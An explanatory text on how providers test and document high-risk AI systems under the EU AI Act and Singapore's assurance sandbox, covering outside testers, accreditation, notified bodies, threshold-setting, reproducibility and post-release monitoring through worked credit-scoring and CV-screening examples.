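The AI Act and Singapore's Starter Kit leave providers to set limits that suit their systems. A fixed pass mark has some advantages. Companies know in advance what they must achieve, competitors face the same limit, and nobody can pick a lenient figure and then write a justification for it. Outsiders also have a definite limit to enforce. If British rules had capped the difference in false positives between ethnic groups, police forces would have found it harder to lobby for the biased setting. Canmetin and colleagues suggest clear and possibly legally binding accuracy thresholds for high-stakes uses.

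The ACLU of Florida, a civil liberties group, objects that requiring a minimum score could hide deeper problems with face recognition and overstate how safe it is in real life. A pass may also end the discussion of whether police should use the technology at all. Companies have little reason to improve once they reach the mark, and they can prepare for the test instead of improving the product.

A single pass mark also can't suit every use. With a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, a passport gate that compares each traveller with one photograph will rarely let an impostor through. At the same rate, comparing a suspect with all of the more than 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database would produce about 190 false matches per search. (Some search algorithms don't compare photographs one by one, so their error rates need their own test.) A pass mark strict enough for the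 database might make the gate reject many genuine travellers. The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) cautions that claims of high accuracy depend on what people use the technology for, and on whom.

This is a good argument against a single pass mark for all face recognition, but a weaker argument against a pass mark for passport gates. An authority could prescribe the measurement and a minimum for each common use, and require providers to justify a stricter limit where their system poses more risk. For consumer credit, it might fix how lenders measure wrongful refusals and cap the difference between groups. For recruitment, it could cap the effect of changing an applicant's name, but it could not set a minimum for good hiring because it would have no measure of it.

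## Using outside testers, test facilities and regulatory sandboxes

The bank and the screening assistant's provider both go through internal control, so neither has to let anyone else test its system. Both may still want outside testing, because developers tend to test for faults they have already thought of, a small company may not employ anyone who knows how to attack a language model, and customers have little reason to trust a supplier's own figures.

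| Outside party | Who pays | Access | What the provider gets | Legal weight under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial tester | The provider | Whatever the contract allows | A test report, often confidential | Evidence for the provider's file |
| EU test facility | Public funds, often with a contribution from the provider | Agreed for each project | A test report | The same as a commercial report |
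| Regulatory sandbox | The state, though larger firms may pay a fee | Set out in a plan agreed with the authority | Written proof and an exit report | Authorities and notified bodies must consider both favourably |
| Government AI institute | The state | Agreed with the developer, usually of a large model | Sometimes a published report | None laid down |
| Notified body | The provider | Documentation, and more tests if needed | A certificate, if the system passes | Compulsory for some systems |

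A specialist can attack the assistant through its ordinary interface, but also needs the provider's instructions and logs to find the cause of a fault. Outside testing is harder for the bank because Article 4a bars other parties from accessing the sensitive records the bank uses to check for ethnic bias. An outside tester would probably have to write the test, let the bank's staff run it and work from the totals, trusting that the staff used the right records.

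Government institutes mostly test the models that products are built on. IMDA, for example, released a joint testing report with Japan as part of an international network of such institutes. Providers can't normally book these tests, though any developer can enter NIST's face recognition tests.

### Singapore's pilot

Singapore has published the most detailed record of companies using outside testers for AI products. IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025. By May they had paired 17 organisations that use generative AI with 16 testing firms. According to the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, each application had to be live or about to go live, and the tester had to come from a different organisation. The testers examined whole applications and did not review company procedures.

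The applications included chatbots, summarisers, translators and code generators. Twelve served an organisation's own staff and five served outsiders. Most participants wanted to know about accuracy and robustness, compliance with rules for their use, and harmful content. The testers rarely used ready-made benchmarks, except to check for harmful content in applications open to outsiders. They usually used test sets specific to each application, and many added red teaming or simulations to cover unusual cases.

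The AI Verify Foundation reports that deciding what to test was "a non-trivial exercise". In a comment the foundation published, Martin Saerbeck of the testing firm AIQURIS said that running tests and computing numbers was the easy part, and that knowing which tests to run and how to interpret them was hard. One reason, according to Matthew Dodgson of PwC, was that businesses wanted outputs that matched their internal standards, which were often subjective, such as whether a text would engage a customer.

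These are only impressions, and they come partly from people who sell advice on what to test. But they fit the bank's own difficulty in choosing a fairness measure and a limit.

The pilot gives little evidence of how reliable the testers were, because it paired each organisation with one tester and didn't check whether a second would have found the same faults. In the AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, participants ask for standards under which two testers of the same system reach the same outcome, and for a scheme to accredit testing firms.

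### The continuing programme

In July 2025 the pilot became a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. A company goes through it in four steps:

1. It applies, and IMDA and the Foundation assess the application.
2. They introduce it to suitable testers, and it chooses one and negotiates the terms.
3. The company and the tester complete the tests and write a case study within three months.
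4. IMDA and the Foundation publish the case study.

IMDA's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) sets out the terms. The tester runs every test, on its own computers or the company's. IMDA charges nothing for introductions, but the tester may charge for its work. In 2025 IMDA was still arranging to cover part of these fees, giving preference to tests carried out in Singapore.

The case study has to describe the application, its risks, the tests, the thresholds and the difficulties, but the results stay confidential between the company and the tester. This makes the case studies more useful to other testers than to customers. For example, a recruiter might learn how a firm tested a screening tool for bias, but not how much bias it found.

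Regulators can take part unless the company declines to involve them, but they aren't expected to say whether the application complies with the law. Participants may still learn something about their own methods. Andrews reports in *Singapore offers potential blueprint for AI sandbox initiatives* that Standard Chartered, a British bank, used the pilot to compare its approach with an outside firm's. The bank's application was still at the trial stage that autumn.

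The credit scorer wouldn't qualify for the programme, which is for applications built on language models and similar systems. The screening assistant might, but only if testing it would add to what IMDA already knows. IMDA could turn away a CV-screening tool simply because it had already tested several like it.

### Sandboxes under the AI Act

In the EU, an AI regulatory sandbox is a controlled environment in which a provider develops or tests a system before release, under a plan agreed with the authority. The EU's 2026 amendment gives member states until 2 August 2027 to have at least one sandbox in operation, alone or jointly. That is only four months before the high-risk requirements apply to credit scoring and recruitment. The AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for AI, may open another sandbox for the systems it oversees, which include many that a company builds on its own general-purpose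 model. The screening assistant is not among them because its provider rents its model from another company.

When a provider leaves a sandbox, the authority issues an exit report on the activities and results, along with written proof of the activities if the provider asks for it. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, notified bodies and market surveillance authorities must take both documents "positively into account" to speed up conformity assessment to a reasonable extent. The bank has no notified body, so an exit report would help it mainly if an authority later questioned its declaration of conformity.

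CADE's *The European Commission launches consultation on draft rules for AI regulatory sandboxes* summarises the Commission's draft of the detailed rules. Small and medium-sized companies would take part for free, while larger ones might have to cover costs. Only systems not yet on the market or undergoing significant modification would be eligible. The exit documents would be evidence of participation and learning but would not serve as a declaration of conformity.

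A sandbox exit report may contain no test results. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes sandboxes as places to examine new and complex legal questions, where testing in real conditions is optional. A provider could spend months getting good advice on whether its system is high-risk and leave without any measurement of the system's accuracy.

Standards may also vary between countries. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) warned in April that authorities would have unequal resources and that providers might choose the less strict sandboxes. The Commission had not yet adopted the detailed rules then. It has since proposed a recommendation on sandboxes for innovative products of every kind, which Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, reads as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation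 from the bottom up. Member states agreed on its common principles in December, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). A recommendation isn't binding, so it can't stop an authority from being lenient.

### Luxembourg's test environment

The Luxembourg Institute of Science and Technology (LIST) has for several years run an AI sandbox for testing models, which is not a regulator's programme. The University of Luxembourg's *New open-source tool accelerates testing for trustworthy artificial intelligence* (2026) lists the City of Luxembourg, a local bank and the French AI company Mistral AI among the sandbox's users. In June 2026, the Luxembourg AI Factory, which has EU and national funding, released the AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator. LIST and the university developed this free software, which lets other organisations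 set up a similar environment.

The software addresses a practical problem in sandboxes. A fairness toolkit, an attack tool and a checklist all report in different forms, but an authority has to read the results together. Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator*, describe the steps, which for the screening assistant would look like this:

1. The provider fills in a form about the assistant's sector, users and risks. A language model turns the answers into a standard profile, which the provider can correct.
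2. A tester consults the provider and picks tests from a catalogue. The authority can insist on a minimum set.
3. The participants settle who may see what, so that a lawyer and an engineer get different views of the results.
4. The software sets up the environment, runs the tests and converts the results to one format. It stores each result with the data and settings behind it.
5. It produces a report that the authority can attach to the exit report.

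The interface for plugging in tests and the shared data format are meant to stay stable, but developers can replace every other part of the design. Ten plug-ins work so far. Those for language models cover bias, jailbreaks and performance in several languages, among other things, and those for classifiers like the credit scorer cover accuracy, explanations and changes in the data. Everything can run on the provider's own machines, which would suit the bank.

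The shared format makes results easier to collect, but it doesn't make them comparable. Scores of 0.9 for resisting attacks and 0.9 for classifying borrowers can be stored in the same database, but their average would be meaningless.

The software also keeps a log that makes tampering visible. It computes a short code, called a hash, from each entry, combines the hashes in pairs, and repeats this until a single root hash remains. Changing an old entry also changes the root, so an authority that kept a copy of the earlier root can detect the change. The log can't reveal a bad test that the provider ran elsewhere and never recorded.

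LIST tried parts of the system in a pilot run by EUSAIR, an EU-funded project that helps prepare for national sandboxes. The pilot tested an Italian start-up's assistant, which helps companies write data-protection assessments in three languages. A public set of attacks succeeded against the assistant in what Buscemi and colleagues call a "non-trivial proportion" of cases. The start-up added safeguards, and results improved in a second run. EUSAIR, acting in place of a national authority, attached the resulting report to its official exit report.

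The pilot shows that the reporting works and that testing before release can lead to repairs, but not how safe the assistant became. Buscemi and colleagues give no success rates, and a second run on the same benchmark can't rule out that the safeguards work mainly against familiar attacks. The pilot also left out the profile form, the log and the software that runs the tests. LIST ran both sets of tests separately and imported the results.

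Buscemi and colleagues compare their own software with other tools on 11 requirements and give it full marks on eight, five of which the pilot didn't test. They wrote the requirements themselves, partly from their experience in the pilot, so the comparison is more useful as a list of what a sandbox needs than as a ranking.

Buscemi and colleagues acknowledge that the language model sometimes named the wrong sector in the profile or left out groups of people whom the system affects. Nobody has measured how often this happens. If the assistant's profile omitted rejected candidates, the tester might never look for the tests that matter to them. A provider can also influence the choice of tests and make its system look good by leaving some out. The software records the choice in the report, so an authority can see what was not tested. Buscemi and colleagues leave open who should have the final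 say over the tests.

### EU test facilities and support for authorities

The EU also helps pay for Testing and Experimentation Facilities, where companies can try out AI products in realistic conditions. The facilities specialise in manufacturing, healthcare, farming and food, and cities. A maker of hospital software or farm robots may find suitable equipment and staff there, but none of the facilities specialises in credit scoring or recruitment. According to Buscemi and colleagues, the draft sandbox rules acknowledge that the facilities are important for sandboxes, so an authority may eventually send participants there for testing.

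The "Union AI testing support structures" in Article 84 of the Act sound similar but will serve regulators. The European Commission's *Article 84* requires the Commission to designate at least one. The recital quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 84 Union AI Testing Support Structures* gives their purpose as supporting enforcement and strengthening member states' capacities. The Commission does not appear to have designated any by early December 2026. Until it does, an authority that doubts the bank's figures will need its own experts or a hired laboratory.

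### What accreditation would require of a laboratory

A customer who can't judge a testing firm's work might look for accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories. Accreditation covers specific tests. IAS, an American accreditation body, lists what assessors examine in *ISO/IEC Standard 17025*, including staff, methods, equipment and the validity of results. Three of the standard's requirements are especially hard to meet when testing AI.

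The laboratory has to validate its method by showing that it suits the purpose. For the test that swaps names on CVs, it could introduce a bias of known size. Suppose the assistant recommends 40% of candidates for interview, and the laboratory adds a program that overturns a random 5% of the recommendations for women. This should widen the gap between men and women by 2 percentage points, which a sound method should detect. Validation on one assistant may not carry over to another that ranks candidates instead of recommending them.

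The provider's own test found a gap of 1.6 points, with an interval from 0.8 to 2.4. Suppose a second laboratory uses different names and job descriptions and finds 3.6 points, with an interval from 2.8 to 4.4. The difference is 2 points, give or take 1.1, so chance doesn't explain it. The intervals account for sampling error, but not for each laboratory's choice of names and jobs. If the result is supposed to hold for CVs in general, the measurement uncertainty is much wider than 0.8 points either way. With a limit of 3 points, that wider uncertainty can affect whether the laboratory can say the assistant passed.

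To be impartial, a laboratory must identify and deal with pressures on its judgement. For example, a testing firm has a reason to find faults if it also sells safeguards, or to overlook them if it hopes for another contract. A company's in-house laboratory can also be accredited if it controls such pressures, so accreditation doesn't mean that a laboratory is independent of the provider.

Open methods make the first two demands easier to meet. A second laboratory can run the same code on the same CVs, and if the results differ, the two can trace the cause. An assessor can check how the software treats an unreadable answer. With a closed tool, the laboratory can only try cases with known answers and has to assume that the rest work too. As with public benchmarks, the laboratory should still keep some of the CVs secret.

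Accreditation bodies still have few agreed methods to accredit. The European accuracy standard is unfinished, and many benchmarks become too easy within a year or two. The standard lets laboratories validate their own methods, but two accredited laboratories could then measure bias differently and disagree. Spoof detection is further along because ISO/IEC 30107-3 gives every laboratory the same way to test and report.

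It is hard to name a laboratory whose accreditation clearly covers accuracy or bias tests for systems like the two examples. The Polish Centre for Accreditation's *Certyfikat akredytacji Nr AB 261* (2025) confirms that the laboratories of an institute for artificial intelligence and cybersecurity in Katowice meet ISO/IEC 17025. The institute's name could mislead a buyer, because the certificate refers to a separate document for the accredited activities, which may not include AI tests.

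Accreditation of management system certifiers has moved faster. BMTA's *BSI achieves first UKAS accreditation for AI management system certification* (2026) reports that UKAS has finished its pilot and accredited its first certifier for ISO/IEC 42001, the standards company BSI. That accreditation doesn't cover tests of AI products.

### How many notified bodies are there?

Notified bodies don't strictly need accreditation. Under the article reproduced by Springlex, a body without an accreditation certificate can give the national authority other evidence of its competence. It must also be independent and free of conflicts of interest, according to DATUREX's *Recital 126*.

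The number of bodies notified under the AI Act is probably still small. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reported that some member states were late in appointing the authorities that designate these bodies. The proposal for the 2026 amendment, published by IPEX, shows that the Commission had planned but not yet issued its guidelines on the bodies' competences and designation.

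A provider can choose only among the bodies that can assess its kind of system. The European Commission's *Article 35* requires the Commission to publish a list of notified bodies and the activities each is notified for. A maker of biometric software should check that list before signing a contract, because a body qualified to assess medical devices may have no authority to assess face recognition.

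### Who chooses the tester, and who pays?

In most of these arrangements, the company under test picks and pays the tester. This can distort the evidence even when the testers are honest. Suppose the assistant has a serious weakness that a competent firm would miss one time in five, because each firm has time to try only some attacks. If the provider hires five firms and their results are independent, the chance that at least one report misses the weakness is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The provider can then show customers that report and keep the others confidential.

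Public money won't cover every test, so providers will still have to pay for some, but someone else can choose the tester. The 2026 amendment takes this approach for the few systems that both fall under the AI Office and need third-party assessment, such as certain biometric systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Commission appoints a notified body to assess these systems on its behalf, and the provider pays that body directly. For other systems that need third-party assessment, the provider can choose its own notified body. The current shortage of notified bodies may make this less harmful, because a body with a long waiting list has little need to please any one customer.

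The assistant's provider could get some of the same protection by contract. It could fix the tests and limits before work starts, pay the full fee whatever the result, and let its largest customers choose the testing firm from a shortlist. It should also give customers a list of every outside test it has commissioned in the past two years, including those it stopped early, and let the testers confirm that the list is complete as far as they know.

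## Putting test results into the conformity file

Article 11 of the AI Act requires technical documentation that shows the system complies, in a form clear enough for an authority to check. A toolkit's report gives the results of one tool on one set of data, and a collection of such reports is not enough. The provider must complete the documentation before release, keep it up to date and hold it for ten years afterwards.

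The bank assesses itself, but according to the amended text printed by Osborne Clarke, its financial supervisor normally enforces the Act for its credit systems. The supervisor can see the documentation and all the training and test data. It can also demand the source code if it needs the code to assess conformity and other checks have proved insufficient.

### What Annex IV asks for

The European Commission's *Annex IV* sets out the minimum contents of the file. Point 2(g) covers most of the testing, and a toolkit can supply only part of each item:

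| Annex IV item | What a toolkit can supply | What a person has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Test procedures and data, 2(g) | Settings, tool version, number of records | Where the records came from and whom they leave out |
| Metrics, 2(g) | The computed values | The limits, and when the provider set them |
| Potentially discriminatory impacts, 2(g) | Rates for each labelled group | Which groups matter, and which are too small to judge |
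| Test logs, 2(g) | A record of each run | A list of all runs, including failed and abandoned ones |
| Dated and signed reports, 2(g) | A date | The signature of a responsible person |
| Known limits and accuracy for specific groups, 3 | Figures for each group | Foreseeable harms, and conditions in which accuracy falls |
| Why the metrics are appropriate, 4 | Nothing | The whole explanation |
| Changes and monitoring, 6 and 9 | Version numbers, charts of incoming data | What changed and why, and who acts on a warning |

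Point 2(g) requires "all test reports", so a bank that runs a fairness test five times can't file only the best result. A provider must also keep test logs for ten years, because they are part of the technical documentation, but may discard records of the system's everyday use after as little as six months.

Smaller companies, which may include the screening assistant's provider, can use a simplified form that the Commission has to draw up. The form shortens the paperwork, but these companies still have to do the same testing.

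### Justifying a threshold

The bank has to justify the limits it sets, and it can draw its reasons from four places.

All 2,000 people in the bank's test had received loans from the officers the network would replace, and 600 of them didn't repay. That 30% isn't a fair measure of the officers' errors, because the records leave out everyone they wrongly refused. For a fairer comparison, the bank asks its officers to judge 500 of the applications again without seeing the outcomes. They refuse 12% of the people who repaid and approve 20% of those who didn't. A network that meets a limit of 8% on both errors would clearly do better than the officers.

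**The cost of each error.** Suppose the bank gains B when it lends to someone who repays and loses L when it lends to someone who doesn't. If p is the chance of repayment, lending is worthwhile when pB > (1 − p)L, which means

p > L / (L + B)

If the bank loses an average of €2,500 on a default and earns €900 on a repaid loan, it should approve people whose chance of repaying is above 74%. But a refused applicant who would have repaid also loses money, say €1,600 in extra interest at a more expensive lender. Adding this to the bank's €900 lowers the cut-off to 50%, the one the bank uses. Both errors then cost €2,500, so it is reasonable to set the same limit for both. The calculation leaves out the harm that a default does to the borrower, which would push the cut-off back up.

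Another lender's error rate is hard to interpret without its repayment rate. If 95% of that lender's customers repay, a system that approves everybody is wrong only 5% of the time, the same error rate as the bank's network.

**The people affected.** Applicants can't work out a statistical limit for the bank, but they can change its view of which error is worse. A self-employed applicant, for example, might explain that a refusal in a slow month can lose her a contract, or that she would mind the refusal less if a person reviewed it within two days. The bank should record what applicants asked for and, if it decided otherwise, why.

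The bank also needs to give a reason for the 10-point limit on the gap between men's and women's approval rates. In its first test, 80% of the men and 70% of the women repaid, so even a perfect predictor would have produced a 10-point gap. The limit stops the network from widening this existing difference. By setting the limit there, the bank also accepts the difference as a legitimate fact about risk, and it should say so in the file because its supervisor may disagree.

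### Why the limit has to come first

A pass is evidence that a network is good only if a bad network would have been less likely to pass. The bank requires the whole 95% interval for the rate of wrongful refusals to lie below 8%. In a test on 1,400 people who repaid, a network with a true rate of 5% would pass almost every time, and one with a true rate of 12% would almost never pass. If the bank instead set the limit just above the result after seeing it, both networks would pass every time, so a pass would not be evidence that the network is good.

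Choosing the measure after the test has much the same effect. The bank's first network showed a gap of 7 points or none, depending on the measure, and a team under pressure would be tempted to report no gap.

The bank should date the document that records its measures and limits, and give a copy to someone outside the development team. If the bank later changes a limit, it needs fresh data to test against the new one.

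### An assurance case for the credit scorer

An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. The Act doesn't require one by that name, but it is a good way to connect the separate items in Annex IV. The bank's top claim might be:

*Version 2.3 of the credit scorer is accurate, fair and robust enough to decide applications for consumer loans of up to €20,000, provided that staff handle every application outside its tested range.*

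| Sub-claim | Evidence, with 95% intervals | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| It refuses at most 8% of people who would repay and approves at most 8% of those who wouldn't | 2,000 held-out borrowers: 5% (4% to 6%) and 5% (3% to 7%) | All of them had already received loans |
| Approval rates for men and women differ by less than 10 points | 10,000 recent applicants: 61% of men, 54% of women, a gap of 7 points (5 to 9) | Whether the refused applicants would have repaid |
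| The error rate for self-employed women is within 3 points of everyone else's | 8 errors in 80 cases: a difference of 5 points (−1 to 12) | **Not shown: the group is too small** |
| Rounding an income changes fewer than 1 decision in 1,000 | No changes in 3,000 applications | Other kinds of error in the data |
| A higher income never lowers the score by more than 0.001 | A formal proof, confirmed by a second verifier | Incomes above €500,000, and any other set of weights |

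The second and fourth sub-claims don't depend on repayment records, so the bank could test them on recent applications, including those its loan officers had refused.

The bank also has to argue that these sub-claims are enough to support the top claim, which is usually the weakest step. For example, the network approves 59% of applicants under 30 and 77% of older ones, although its error rates for the two groups are the same. The table has no line on age, so a reader could accept every line and never learn of the 18-point gap. The bank has to either change the network or add the gap as evidence against its claim and explain why it accepts the gap. Cybersecurity and human oversight need their own sub-claims.

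The third sub-claim will take time to settle. Even if the network is equally accurate for self-employed women, the bank would need about 780 of them in the test to have an 80% chance of showing it, almost ten times as many as it has. If it lends to 400 such women a year, it needs nearly two more years of lending, and then has to wait for the repayments.

Until then, the bank can have staff review every refusal of a self-employed applicant, man or woman. This reduces the harm from wrongful refusals but does nothing about wrongful approvals. Article 9 requires that the remaining risk be "judged to be acceptable", so a named person has to decide whether the review is enough and sign that decision.

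The wording of each finding matters as much as the structure:

| Careless | Defensible |
|---|---|
| "Passed the toolkit's fairness test." | "Version 2.3 approved 61% of men and 54% of women among 10,000 applicants from January to June. The gap of 7 points (95% interval 5 to 9) is below the 10-point limit that we set on 2 March, before the test." |
| "No significant bias against self-employed women." | "We tested only 80 self-employed women. Their error rate could be anywhere from 4% to 19%, so we can't claim equal accuracy. Staff review refusals of all self-employed applicants." |
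| "Formally verified." | "For incomes from €0 to €500,000, two verifiers proved that a raise never lowers the score by more than 0.001. The proof doesn't cover accuracy or bias." |

All three careless statements could be true. The problem with the first is that toolkits offer many fairness measures, and almost any network will pass at least one.

### What a notified body can inspect and rerun

The bank and the assistant's provider don't need a notified body, but a maker of face recognition software may. The European Commission's *Annex VII* gives such a body increasing access to the system:

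1. It examines the technical documentation and, where relevant, gets full access to the training, validation and test data, if necessary remotely.
2. It can ask the provider for more evidence or more tests.
3. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself.
4. If nothing else is sufficient, it can make a reasoned request for the trained model, including its parameters.

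This order is awkward for formal proofs, because nobody can rerun a verifier without the network's weights. A provider that relies on a proof should offer the weights from the start, or supply a proof that a separate program can check.

The provider must also declare that it hasn't made the same application to another notified body, so it can't apply to several at once and keep the most favourable decision. If the training data fall short of the requirements, the provider has to retrain the system before it applies again. A certificate for a system on the Annex III list lasts at most four years, and the notified body may run further tests during its periodic audits. Germany's electrical engineering association, VDE, expects a forthcoming European standard, prEN 18285, to specify the types of evidence needed for each requirement. This should make notified bodies more consistent.

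An assessor who reruns a test and gets a different result needs to know whether the system or the set-up has changed. The provider should therefore keep:

- the exact model and data files, each with a hash to reveal later changes
- a container, which packages the test software with all the libraries it uses, so that it runs the same way on another machine
- every setting, including the seeds, the numbers that start a program's random choices
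- the type of processor and the number format, because a container doesn't control how the hardware rounds
- the raw outputs as well as the scores

A result obtained with a fixed seed is repeatable but may not be typical. Suppose an attack finds a harmful change with 30% of seeds. A single run would miss it 70% of the time, while ten runs with different seeds would all miss it less than 3% of the time. The provider should choose a list of seeds before testing and report the results for all of them. Otherwise it could keep trying seeds until the attack failed.

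Some tests can't be repeated. The company behind the screening assistant's language model may withdraw the version tested. An assessor could then rescore the saved answers to find grading mistakes, but couldn't check whether the assistant would give the same answers again. The bank can't repeat its test for ethnic bias either, because it must delete the sensitive records once it has corrected the bias. It can keep the code, the totals and a note of the deletion, but this evidence will be weaker than the evidence for its other tests.

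### When a change calls for new tests

Under the Act, a substantial modification triggers a new conformity assessment. The Act defines this as a change after release that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. Many changes that don't meet this definition still call for new tests.

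Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, uses an example to show how unclear the boundary of a substantial modification is. A retailer buys a tool that screens applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer's HR department then uses it to assess employees for promotion and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. That is probably a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the provider of the modified system, with all of a provider's duties. Schnurr leaves open whether four milder changes would also qualify: using the tool for all vacancies, retraining it on the latest year of applications, lowering the shortlist cut-off, and replacing the underlying language model.

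For the two systems here, the answers might look like this:

| Change | Tests to repeat | New conformity assessment? |
|---|---|---|
| The bank retrains its network on newer loans | All of them, including the proof | No, if the bank planned the retraining and the results stay within its limits |
| The bank lowers the cut-off from 0.50 to 0.45 | Accuracy, approval rates and changed decisions | Probably not, if the original assessment covered that range |
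| The assistant's provider changes language model | All of them | Probably, unless the original assessment planned for it |
| A customer uses the assistant for promotions | New tests on employees | Probably, with the customer as provider |
| The bank updates its fairness toolkit | The affected calculations, on stored outputs | No, because the credit scorer hasn't changed |

The EU's general guide to product rules, which Schnurr cites, lets a manufacturer skip tests on aspects that a modification doesn't affect. A bank that retrains a neural network can skip few tests, because nearly all the weights change. It can skip more if it only changes the cut-off, because the scores stay the same and the proof of the income rule still holds.

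A provider can reduce the number of new assessments by planning changes in advance. The bank could describe its yearly retraining in the original file, with the data it will use, the tests it will run and the limits the new network must meet. It must also list planned changes in the instructions for use. The Act expressly exempts such planned changes from a new assessment for systems that keep learning after release. The general definition of a substantial modification seems to allow the same for other systems. "We may switch to any better language model" is probably too vague to count as a plan, because the provider can't assess the risks of a model that doesn't exist yet.

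Small changes can add up. If each yearly retraining raised the rate of wrongful refusals by half a percentage point, the rate would rise from 5% to 8% in six years, though no single step would look important. The bank should therefore compare each new network with the one it originally assessed as well as with last year's. Schnurr suggests that regulators could periodically check whether a series of small updates has become substantial, though he also wants routine updates to stay outside the regime. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the companies that gave support or input to the series in which his paper appeared. They have an obvious interest in keeping routine updates outside the regime, but the recommendation is still sensible, since a bank that fears a new assessment may leave a faulty network in place. As of June 2026, the Commission had not yet published its guidelines on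 the subject.

A system's behaviour can change even if nobody modifies it. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one system to rate patients' risk before surgery, and a second system uses those ratings to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. An update that improves the ratings can make the alarms worse. The bank faces the same danger if a credit bureau changes how it calculates a figure that the network takes as an input.

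A new tool version may show that the old evidence was wrong, even though it doesn't alter the system. The bank should run the old and new versions on the same stored data and trace any difference to its cause. If the old version had a bug that affected a proof, the bank has to withdraw the proof from its file and reconsider every claim that relied on it.

### Correcting the estimates after release

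Article 72 requires providers to collect data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime and check that it still complies. The plan for this monitoring is part of the technical documentation, so the provider has to write it before release. The Commission must publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027, only three months before the requirements apply to credit scoring and recruitment.

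Suppose the bank approves 6,000 loans in the first year, and 240 of the borrowers (4%) fail to repay. In the test before release, 30 of the 1,360 people the network approved (2.2%) had failed to repay, with an interval up to 3.1%. The interval for the new figure runs from 3.5% to 4.5%, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The economy may have weakened, or the applicants may differ from the past borrowers in the test. The bank can compare these loans with those its staff approved in the same months. Whatever the cause, the bank can no longer rely on the old estimate and has to update its file.

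The first year's results don't show whether the network still meets the 8% limit on wrongful approvals. That limit is a share of everyone who wouldn't repay, including people who were refused a loan, and the bank never learns whether those people would have repaid. The monitoring plan therefore needs a limit on something the bank can observe, such as no more than 3% of approved borrowers failing to repay. When staff overturn the network's refusals, the bank gets some information about the people the network would have turned away. But staff will tend to approve the strongest of these applicants, who will repay more often than refused applicants in general would.

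The screening assistant's provider never receives repayment records, but it can track how often recruiters overrule the assistant, investigate complaints and run the same set of test CVs every month. A sudden change in the results on those CVs could reveal that the company behind the language model has altered it without notice. The provider depends on its customers for much of this information. The Act requires them to monitor the assistant and pass on relevant findings, but the provider would be wise to specify in the contract which figures they must send.

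If monitoring shows that a system no longer complies, the provider must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Some failures are also serious incidents, including those that cause death, serious injury or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights. The provider must generally report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it. Before telling the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause, so it should keep a working copy of the faulty version.
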